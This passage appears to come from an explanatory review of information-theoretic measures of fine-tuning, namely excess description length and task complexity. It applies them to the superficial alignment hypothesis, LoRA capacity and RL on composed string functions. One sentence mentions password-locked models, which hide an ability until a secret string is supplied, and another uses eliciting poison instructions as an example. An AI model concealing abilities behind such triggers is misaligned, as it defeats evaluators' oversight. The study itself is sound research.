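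Random labels are therefore a useful control, although their EDL isn't always exactly zero. A model that at first gives half its probability to text outside the list of options needs one extra bit per label until it learns the list. A model that memorizes random labels may become overconfident about new ones, which pushes its EDL below zero.

#### One label and many rules

A single label can identify which rule applies, as in the earlier example of a learner with many equally likely rules. If there are 1,024 rules and each predicts a different first answer, encoding the first answer takes 10 bits and encoding later ones takes none. The EDL is therefore 10 bits, however many questions the rule answers.

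Donoway and colleagues go further and suggest that a yes-or-no label could add only 1 bit to the EDL while removing log₂ m bits of uncertainty about which of m rules applies. Their proof assumes that only one rule predicts the observed label and that the rules divide equally among the possible labels. Both assumptions can hold only if there are as many rules as labels. For a learner who updates by Bayes' rule among equally likely rules, a label takes as many bits to encode as it removes from the uncertainty about the rule. If half of the 1,024 rules predict "yes", a "yes" takes 1 bit and leaves 512 rules. If only one rule predicts "yes", a "yes" takes 10 bits and leaves that rule.

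Elicitation can still take few bits, because pre-training may leave only a few plausible rules to choose from. If the three kinds of answer to "What is 2 + 2?" are equally likely, one example is enough to choose between them, and it supplies about 1.6 bits.

#### Rare questions

EDL averages over all the questions in the distribution, so it gives little weight to rare ones. A rule that saves 10 bits on one question in 1,000 lowers the average loss by 0.01 bits. The EDL per example can therefore be small even when the model improves a lot on a rare kind of question, which could matter if those questions are the dangerous ones.

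#### Tasks with many parts

Some abilities require a model to learn many separate things. Donoway and colleagues model such a task as K equally common parts. Each answer takes Δ extra bits until the model has seen one example of the same part. After n examples, the average EDL is approximately

EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

For 100 parts and Δ = 5 bits, the formula gives these values:

| Training examples | Parts seen, on average | EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
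|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 39 | 45 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 63 | 132 | 1.32 |
| 179 | 83 | 267 | 1.49 |
| 500 | 99 | 480 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 0.50 |

At first, each new example raises the average return. After 10 examples, the model has received about 10 surprising answers but still fails on 90 percent of new questions, so nearly all the bits Alice sent are subtracted again. As the model masters more parts, a smaller share is subtracted. Once it has seen most parts, new examples mainly repeat what it knows, and the average return falls.

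Donoway and colleagues describe the EDL as accelerating until the model has seen nearly every part, which takes about K ln K examples, or 460 here. But by their formula, the total EDL stops accelerating earlier, at n = K, and the EDL per example peaks at about 1.79K examples, when the model has seen 83 percent of the parts.

A rise in EDL per example is the proposed sign that fine-tuning taught the model a task, but an experiment can miss it. For a task with 10 parts, EDL per example peaks at about 18 examples. If the smallest training set has 32 examples, EDL per example only falls, as it would if the model already knew the task before fine-tuning.

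#### Format first

The format of the answers can also hide the rise. Suppose a model's unfamiliarity with the format initially adds 3 bits to each answer, falling steadily to zero over 10 examples. Its lack of the ability initially adds another 5 bits to each answer, falling steadily to zero over 1,000 examples. A run of 10 examples has an EDL of about 15 bits, nearly all of it from the format. The EDL per example is 1.5 bits for a run of 10, 0.4 bits for a run of 100 and 2.5 bits for a run of 1,000. Someone who stopped at 100 examples would see only a decline and might conclude that the model already had the ability.

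Besides scoring only the answer tokens, Donoway and colleagues suggest teaching the format beforehand, for instance with a few examples in the prompt.

### Varying what the model already knows

*Bits That Count*, the experimental companion to this theory, applies EDL to language models. Donoway and colleagues list Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a TinyStories model with 1 billion. The tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

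As the training set grew, the EDL per token fell steadily when the models already had the ability, but first rose when they had to learn it. According to the abstract of *Bits That Count*, reaching comparable performance took orders of magnitude less information through elicitation than through teaching.

To test whether prior knowledge causes this difference, the researchers changed what a model knew before measuring its EDL on the same task. Comparing different tasks couldn't establish this, because tasks also differ in difficulty, format and answer length. In one case, they first taught the model multiplication written with an operator symbol. A task that had shown the teaching pattern then showed the elicitation pattern, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is the strongest evidence that the curves reflect prior knowledge, but researchers still dispute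 whether it implies a sharp boundary between the two kinds of learning.

In another control, shuffling the labels at random reduced the EDL to nearly zero. Shuffling leaves the format and the frequency of each label unchanged, so neither can have contributed much to the original totals.

#### How much fits in an adapter

*Bits That Count* also uses EDL to predict when a small adapter such as LoRA will perform worse than full fine-tuning. The adapter did worse when EDL exceeded about 1 bit per trained parameter in teaching, or about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation. For an adapter with a million parameters, the limits would be about a million bits for teaching and 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation.

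The limit is lower for elicitation, which is surprising because a parameter can store the same number of bits whatever the model has already learned. Donoway and colleagues suggest the limits reflect how much information each kind of learning requires, but say the theoretical explanation remains open.

Direct measurements of storage confirm that adapters at the lower limit are far from full. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorize sequences of 64 random tokens, each one of 2,048 options, so a sequence contained 704 bits. They measured how far the adapted model's code length for each sequence fell below 704 bits, and added sequences until the total stopped growing. On a small base model, LoRA stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, while full fine-tuning stored about 4. Adapters of the lowest possible rank on two Qwen2.5 models stored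 2 to 2.5 bits per parameter and were still improving slowly when training ended.

These figures don't contradict the EDL limits, because the two measures count different information. Memorizing random sequences doesn't help to predict new ones, so EDL assigns zero bits to everything Tan and colleagues' adapters stored. An adapter that falls behind at 0.1 bits of EDL per parameter may be using much of its capacity for details of its training examples. Its shape may also prevent it from representing the change the task needs.

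An adapter's capacity also depends on where it sits in the network. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored about 50 percent more when placed on the layers that process each position separately than on the attention layers, which combine information from different positions.

Tan and colleagues then trained the same adapter to add three-digit numbers. At equal accuracy, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information about the individual training examples as GRPO did. This fits the idea that imitating demonstrations uses up the adapter's capacity on details that don't matter for the task.

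In a related test, some training answers contained a secret number that the question didn't reveal. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60 percent of those in eight-digit secrets. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a secret by chance and so had no success to learn from.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Task complexity began as an attempt to clarify the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this 2023 hypothesis, language models learn almost all their knowledge in pre-training, and later training mainly teaches them which style or format to use. Supporters pointed out that a few examples, changes to a few parameters or a good prompt can be enough to adapt a model. Critics replied that performance often keeps improving with much more training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that neither side had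 precisely defined the hypothesis.

They define a task as a distribution of questions with a rule for scoring answers. The task complexity at score s, given a model's weights θ, is

C(s | θ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least s, with access to θ

Under the hypothesis, many useful tasks would require a long program without the model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot program length against score rather than choosing a cutoff for either.

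The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a particular string. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, and the same is true of task complexity. But any working program gives an upper limit, because the shortest one can't be longer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many Python programs of three kinds and kept the best ones:

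- Prompt programs contain a compressed prompt, with or without worked examples, and add it to every question.
- Data programs contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering.
- Adapter programs contain the trained numbers of a LoRA adapter, stored at 16 bits each or at a lower precision that the training process selects.

The data programs use Alice and Bob's method, in which the current model decompresses the next batch of examples before each training step. Unlike Bob, who already has the questions, a self-contained program has to include them. The program's length also counts all the bits in the examples, without subtracting those that the final model would still need for new examples.

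### What a few kilobits can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. With an empty prompt, the pre-trained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2 percent. For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

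Most of these bits are ordinary program code. The script for the prompting methods appears to take 3,704 bits, although the paper lists only six script sizes for its seven methods. Most of the shortest programs used prompts. If the programs behind both results did too, their compressed prompts took up only about 650 and 290 bits. As in the experiments that trained a few random weights, part of the improvement may be due to format.

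Further improvements took many more bits. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 reached 78.4 percent on GSM8K with about 1.2 million bits, roughly the size of one photograph, but this was only 6.2 points higher than its score with the shorter program. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as avoiding commas, every model needed slightly more than 10 million bits to reach its best score.

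Prompts usually gave the best results among the shortest programs, training data among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. A compressed file of weight changes can therefore greatly overstate how much information fine-tuning adds. An earlier method compressed such changes to about 1 bit per parameter, or 3 billion bits for SmolLM3, but the compressed GSM8K training data takes only about 30 million bits, and anyone with the base model could use it to repeat the training.

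#### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of development. With random weights, the smaller Olmo3 never exceeded 1.1 percent on GSM8K, whatever program they tried. After pre-training, it could reach 67.6 percent with about 5 million bits.

Pre-trained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4 percent, only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. This is nearly the size of the whole model, whose 3 billion parameters take up 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits at 16 bits each, so the program apparently contained a complete new set of weights. In principle, a program of about 3 × 10⁷ bits, more than a thousand times smaller, could reproduce those weights by training the model on compressed data stored in the program, provided that the training ran identically each time. The programs in the experiments that contained training data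 scored lower, but they used partly different learning rates. The size of the largest program is therefore a poor measure of how much information SmolLM3 lacked.

Post-training is the instruction and reasoning training that developers add to a pre-trained model. After it, SmolLM3 could reach 82.8 percent. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement for SmolLM3 or the smaller Olmo3. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes high scores possible and that, after post-training, a short program is enough to reach them.

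The math and instruction-following results are weak evidence for a general effect of this kind, because both models' post-training data included GSM8K training material and exercises like those in IFEval. The models therefore already had much of the information that a longer program would have contained. To separate the effect of this overlap from a general one, the researchers added two tasks, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They show the curves but don't estimate how much of the drop in program length the overlap explains.

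#### The search that the length leaves out

All the program lengths are upper limits, and nobody knows how close they are to the true minimum. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by storing a few training batches and a few numbers that set how strongly each batch should change the model. This brought no clear improvement, which could mean that the programs were already close to the minimum or that the idea didn't work.

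The length also excludes the effort of finding the program. An adapter may take hours of training on the full dataset, but only its final numbers count toward the length. The 13-number adapter for Qwen would add 208 bits to a script of several thousand bits. Leaving out the search is right if someone else might publish the program, since other people could then copy it without repeating the search. But the length is a poor guide to how hard it will be for the first person to bring out an ability.

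The count depends on the programming language as well. Software libraries don't add to it, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat them as part of the Python system. Changing the language changes every program length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the task. That difference may hardly matter for a result of a million bits, but it could easily exceed a 290-bit prompt.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using task complexity to judge the risk of releasing a model's weights, by measuring how much shorter the program for a dangerous task becomes when it can use the model. If the reduction is small, the release does little to make the task easier. But calculating the reduction requires the length of the shortest program without any model, which they consider difficult to estimate.

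### Comparing the measures with log(1/p)

In the Latin example, each demonstration takes 200 bits before training, 20 for the language and 180 for the wording. If the model always answers in Latin after training on one demonstration, every later demonstration takes 180 bits, as does each new answer. The EDL is therefore 20 bits, which equals log₂(1/p), the behavior's original rarity in bits.

If the model needs 100 demonstrations before it suddenly switches to Latin, the EDL is 2,000 bits. The probability before training, the final policy and the KL divergence of 20 bits per reply are the same in both cases. EDL therefore depends on both how rare a behavior is and how many examples the training method needs.

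| Measure | What it counts | Latin example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum KL divergence | Change in the distribution of replies | 20 bits per reply |
| EDL | Information in the demonstrations that helps to predict new ones | 20 bits if one is enough, 2,000 if it takes 100 |
| Task complexity | Length of the shortest program that produces the behavior | At most about 3,800 bits |

The last figure combines the 112-bit instruction "Reply in Latin" with a script of about 3,700 bits. It would be the same if the base probability were 2⁻⁴⁰, as long as the model still followed the instruction. If the model ignored the instruction, a different short script could draw replies until a language-detection library classified one as Latin. That script would need about a million draws per question at p = 2⁻²⁰ and would never finish in practice at p = 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, but its length would be nearly the same in both cases.

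A long program can also produce a small change in each reply. Olmo3's starting success rate on GSM8K was between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. If its success rate was the same on every problem, reaching 72.2 percent required a divergence of at least 0.6 bits per problem from the top of that range, or 3 bits from the bottom. The program is much longer, at 4,358 bits, but the same program is used for every problem.

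## Whether few-bit elicitation differs from learning

Donoway and colleagues think eliciting an ability and teaching one are different kinds of learning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues place both on a single curve, with no boundary between them. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that language models learn almost everything in pre-training, but its critics think later training often adds real ability. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what it means for a model to already have an ability.

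### The positions

Donoway and colleagues distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one by how excess description length (EDL) changes as the training set grows. When training elicits an ability, the EDL per example falls from the start, and when it teaches one, the EDL per example first rises. *Bits That Count* describes these patterns as signs of the predominant mechanism, so training may do some of both. Donoway and colleagues also warn that EDL doesn't measure understanding. A model could improve its predictions by grasping a rule or by exploiting a statistical shortcut, and the number of bits could be the same. Their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, and they leave reinforcement learning for later work.

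Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model adaptable to a task, for a given budget in bits and a given score, if a program within the budget reaches the score. They see no principled way to choose the budget or the score. With the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3, reaching 78 percent on GSM8K took about 275 times as many bits as reaching 72 percent. Adapting Olmo3 to GSM8K could therefore count as superficial if the required score is 72 percent but not if it is 78 percent.

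Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject an earlier definition of superficial knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counted knowledge as superficial if a model could show it after training only its output layer, which converts internal activations into token scores. They found that this training produced neither short programs nor high accuracy, and they see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what one layer can bring out.

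Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis point to gains that continue as training data grows. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several facts. Scores rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. They also trained two copies of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each. The first, trained on general conversations chosen to teach a good style, solved 14.7 percent of GSM8K test problems. The second, trained on GSM8K solutions, solved 46.5 percent. But GPT-4o preferred the first copy's replies to these problems in 84.4 percent of cases and the second's in only 0.24 percent. Preference-based evidence for the hypothesis may therefore mostly concern style.

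Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type and found that formatting errors had mostly stopped declining after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept declining. This suggests two separate processes, but the power law is evidence for a difference of degree, since a power law has no natural point where one kind of learning ends and another begins.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes a similar objection to the hypothesis. They reply that continued gains refute only the claim that a few examples are enough to reach a model's best performance. A short program can still reach a good score, even if the last few points take far more information.

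Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that the hypothesis is wrong because post-training changes much more than style, but still defends elicitation as the best account of what post-training does. On this view, post-training can bring out a long chain of reasoning.

### What pre-training has already supplied

A small log₂(1/p) may not show that a model already has an ability, since log₂(1/p) is finite for every model, even one with random weights. If an untrained network treats 100,000 tokens as equally likely, each token has a surprisal of 16.6 bits, and a particular 100-token answer has one of about 1,661 bits. That much selection would turn random text into a perfect answer, but nobody would say the network already knew it.

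A more useful figure is how many of these bits pre-training has supplied. Suppose each of the 2¹⁸⁰ Latin replies in the earlier example is 100 tokens long. An untrained network gives the whole set a probability of about 2⁻¹⁴⁸¹, while the pre-trained model gives it 2⁻²⁰, so pre-training has supplied 1,461 bits and left 20. Vergara-Browne and colleagues similarly define the information a model contains about a task as how much shorter the shortest program for the task becomes when it can use the model.

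This figure can still mislead, because some of the bits favor wrong answers as much as the right one. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the base model's training data ended. One question was which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the answer is Miley Cyrus. Suppose her name takes three tokens and the base model gives it a probability of 1 percent. An untrained network would need 49.8 bits to make the name typical, and the base model needs only 6.6. But pre-training supplied the other 43 bits by teaching the model to name a popular singer, and it would have supplied about as many if another singer had topped the list. The remaining 6.6 bits are new knowledge, even though they are few.

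For facts like this one, eliciting differs in kind from teaching. A fact can be latent in a model only if the model's weights would have been different had the fact been different. In information-theoretic terms, the weights and the fact must share mutual information. We can't determine from log₂(1/p) whether they do.

This test doesn't work for reasoning, because the answer to a math problem follows from the question. For such abilities, we need another way to judge how much the model can already do.

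### One switch or a thousand facts

The bits needed to change a model's behavior on one prompt may also change it on many others. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 prompts in Latin with probability 2⁻²⁰, and a single internal switch controls the language. Setting the switch takes 20 bits in total. Teaching the model 1,000 unrelated facts, each with 2²⁰ equally likely answers, takes 20,000 bits.

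The minimum KL divergence is 20 bits per reply in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, but EDL can. If one demonstration is enough to set the switch, the EDL is 20 bits. For the facts, the formula for tasks with many parts gives an EDL that approaches 20,000 bits as the training set grows. A simpler test is to train the model on some of the prompts and try the rest. If the replies to the rest also change to Latin, the prompts share the bits.

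Perhaps the best argument for Donoway and colleagues' distinction is that elicitation changes something many prompts share, while teaching has to supply many separate pieces. But sharing comes in degrees, which supports the opposing view. At 20 bits each, ten switches that each control 100 prompts would take 200 bits, and 100 switches that each control ten prompts would take 2,000.

The proposed sign of teaching, a rise in EDL per example, doesn't provide a natural boundary either. In the toy model of a task with equally common parts, the exact average never rises with one or two parts, but with three it rises until the third example. It would be strange to say that a model is being taught when a task has three parts but not when it has two.

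Donoway and colleagues could reply that tasks may still fall into two distinct groups on a continuous scale. In their experiments, teaching a related skill beforehand lowered the information thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100. If most real tasks take either a few bits or many thousands, the distinction is useful even without an exact boundary. Confirming this would require measuring a broad sample of tasks, including many in between.

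### Finding the bits and using them

A change that takes few bits to specify can still be hard to find. If a model shows an ability only after a random 20-bit password, someone who tries the possible passwords one by one needs about 524,000 guesses on average. If the model's output shows whether each binary digit is right, 20 checks are enough. Someone who already knows the password needs to supply only 20 bits in either case.

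Elicitation can therefore take more work than teaching. The 1,000 unrelated facts contain 20,000 bits, a thousand times as many as the password, but they fit in a 2.5-kilobyte file, and a trainer who has it can start fine-tuning at once. Fine-tuning can also make a password unnecessary, as the experiments on password-locked models showed, but only if the trainer has demonstrations or the locked model sometimes succeeds.

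Donoway and colleagues worry that people with few resources could bring out a model's latent abilities. That concern is serious when a few examples or an obvious instruction would be enough. It is less serious when the only route is a blind search for a 40-bit string, which would take about 550 billion guesses on average. However, once one person finds the string, anyone can use it.

The number of bits doesn't measure how much a change matters, either. Suppose a model can explain how to make a dangerous poison but does so in only one of every 2²⁰ replies to people who ask. Making it always do so takes 20 bits, the same as making another model always answer in Latin. Making a model repeat one particular Latin reply word for word takes 200 bits and might harm nobody. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues call an adaptation superficial, they mean only that a short program can produce it.

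### Composing known skills

Problems that combine several skills a model already has are a good test of these arguments. Suppose a model can apply each of eight functions separately, but gets each step right with probability only 1/32 when they are nested. It solves the whole problem with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about once in a trillion attempts, which in practice means never. If each step fails for a different reason, training has to correct eight separate faults. If they all fail because the model tends to look at only one function, a single change of about 5 bits might correct every step. The model could learn this change from shorter problems, which it sometimes solves.

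Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can produce such a change in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters, for example by removing the vowels or reversing the order, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. A problem's level is the number of functions nested in it. At Level 2, a model might have to predict the output when func_16 is applied to a string and func_2 is then applied to the result.

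Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved single-function problems with the function definitions in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of its correct solutions, so that it had to memorize what each function name meant. In the second stage, the prompts named the functions without defining them. The model was trained on combinations of some of the functions and tested on combinations of the others.

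Yuan and colleagues compared three kinds of second-stage training. Two used reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final string, and the third repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own correct replies.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy at Level 2 | Accuracy at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct replies to Level 2 problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
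| Reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy at Level 4 from about 1 to 15 percent, although the model had never practiced on more than two functions at once. Before this training, more than half of the model's failures on Level 3 problems came from ignoring the nesting, for example by analyzing only one function. Afterwards, it never ignored the nesting, and most failures came from misapplying a single function.

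The improvement carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues first taught a model the basic skills for both tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the string task alone. Its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from about 17 to 35 percent. A model that had learned to compose string functions but lacked the basic skills for Countdown failed completely.

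These results fit the idea that many problems share the same bits. The model improved on functions that it had never practiced combining, on deeper problems and on a different task. Accuracy rose about fivefold at Level 3 and fifteenfold at Level 4, as one would expect if the same improvement helped at every step. (The factor for Level 4 is rough, since a starting accuracy of 1 percent on 256 test problems means only two or three correct answers.)

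The improvement also required only a small change in the distribution of successes. If the success rate was the same on every problem, the minimum KL divergence was about 0.4 bits per problem at both levels. The actual divergence was probably larger, because the training had no KL penalty and the model changed how it reasoned.

#### Whether the skill was new

Yuan and colleagues call composition a new skill, in response to the claim that reinforcement learning only makes a base model's existing solutions more common. In studies supporting that claim, the trained model's advantage over the base model shrinks as both get more attempts at each problem. Yuan and colleagues saw this on Level 1 and Level 2 problems, but on harder ones the advantage grew. At Level 5, it rose from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly 1,000.

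They stopped at about 1,000 attempts because, as they point out, any reasonable model would eventually succeed with unlimited attempts. By this standard, a skill is new if its rarity is more than about 10 bits. With a million attempts, the limit would be about 20 bits, and some of the skills counted as new might no longer qualify. The standard is useful for someone who can make 1,000 attempts, but it is the kind of practical cut-off Vergara-Browne and colleagues declined to choose.

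The result is also arguably elicitation. Llama had presumably seen a lot of ordinary code with nested functions. The first stage then trained it only on solutions to single-function problems, which may have taught it to ignore nesting. Reinforcement learning could have restored its old habit of paying attention to nesting, in which case only applying that habit to functions with unfamiliar names would be new.

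The failure of fine-tuning on correct replies is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both trained the model on its own attempts at the same problems, so demonstrations written by someone else can't explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is an important ingredient. However, fine-tuning used a learning rate 20 times higher and proceeded in rounds, while reinforcement learning updated the model after every 16 problems and also used the failed attempts. Different settings might narrow the gap between the two methods.

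#### Conflicting results

Other experiments give conflicting evidence about where the ability to compose skills comes from. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on two mathematical skills separately and found that they usually failed on problems requiring both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training without composed problems, and their own model also failed when trained only on single functions.

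*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their results. It used chains of calculations in finite fields (arithmetic with a limited set of numbers). Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on problems with three to five parts if the initial fine-tuning had included two-part problems. Otherwise, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills.

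The difficulty of finding a first success may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues' model trained on Level 2 problems, which it could sometimes solve, while the model in *Select and Improve* trained from the start on problems with three to five parts. If it almost never solved one, it had almost no successes to learn from. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar obstacle with chains of four string functions, where direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3 percent accuracy. Supervised training on compositions first brought the model to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 percent, with half as many training tokens in total. This suggests that the model could already compose functions but rarely found a correct solution, although the supervised examples could also have taught it how to compose.

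Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, reached a different conclusion about depth. Their models wrote programs to solve visual puzzles. The models learned to compose from a handful of examples that allowed no shortcut, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but didn't extend it to deeper compositions. Ma and Anand say the examples installed the ability, but someone who associates small amounts of data with elicitation could say they brought out an ability the models already had.

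The ability to compose may not depend on a single change, either. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied which kinds of Countdown solutions a model learns first. The model mastered shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones. It also continued to do poorly on some lopsided arrangements while handling others of the same depth. If one change controlled all composition, depth alone should account for most of the difference in difficulty.

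Some evidence comes from more realistic problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Models with 4 to 30 billion parameters scored 10 to 29 percentage points higher on chains of three problems after training on these pairs than after training on the original problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on composed tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills improved performance on composed tasks much less.

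#### What the results imply for each position

The string experiment fits Donoway and colleagues' view that prior knowledge changes how much a model has to learn. Practice on pairs of functions was enough to improve performance on longer chains when the model already knew the single functions, but practice on strings didn't help with Countdown when the model lacked that game's basic skills. The experiment doesn't show whether composition was elicited or taught, and EDL can't yet be used to settle this because its theory doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Their best reply is that one could replace the rewards with demonstrations and measure EDL on compositions of increasing depth. A steady fall in EDL per example would suggest that the model already knew how to compose.

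For Vergara-Browne and colleagues, whether we call composition new matters little. They could measure how long a program must be to reach a given accuracy at each level, before and after training. A short instruction to evaluate the innermost function first might be enough. But a long program could mean that the search missed a shorter one rather than that the model lacked the ability, especially when the skill is hard to find.

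Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis can point out that the trained model solved many problems that the earlier one almost never solved, and that it did so by reasoning differently. Style alone would not explain this. Defenders can reply that the model had learned every function before reinforcement learning began. But Llama learned these functions in the first stage of fine-tuning, not in pre-training, which weakens that reply.

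A simple experiment could help separate the two readings of the string results. One could give the original Llama nested problems with all the function definitions in the prompt, then repeat the test after the first stage of training. If the original model handled the nesting well and the fine-tuned one ignored it, reinforcement learning mostly repaired damage from the first stage. If the original model also failed, even on functions it could apply separately, the case that the model learned to compose would be much stronger.
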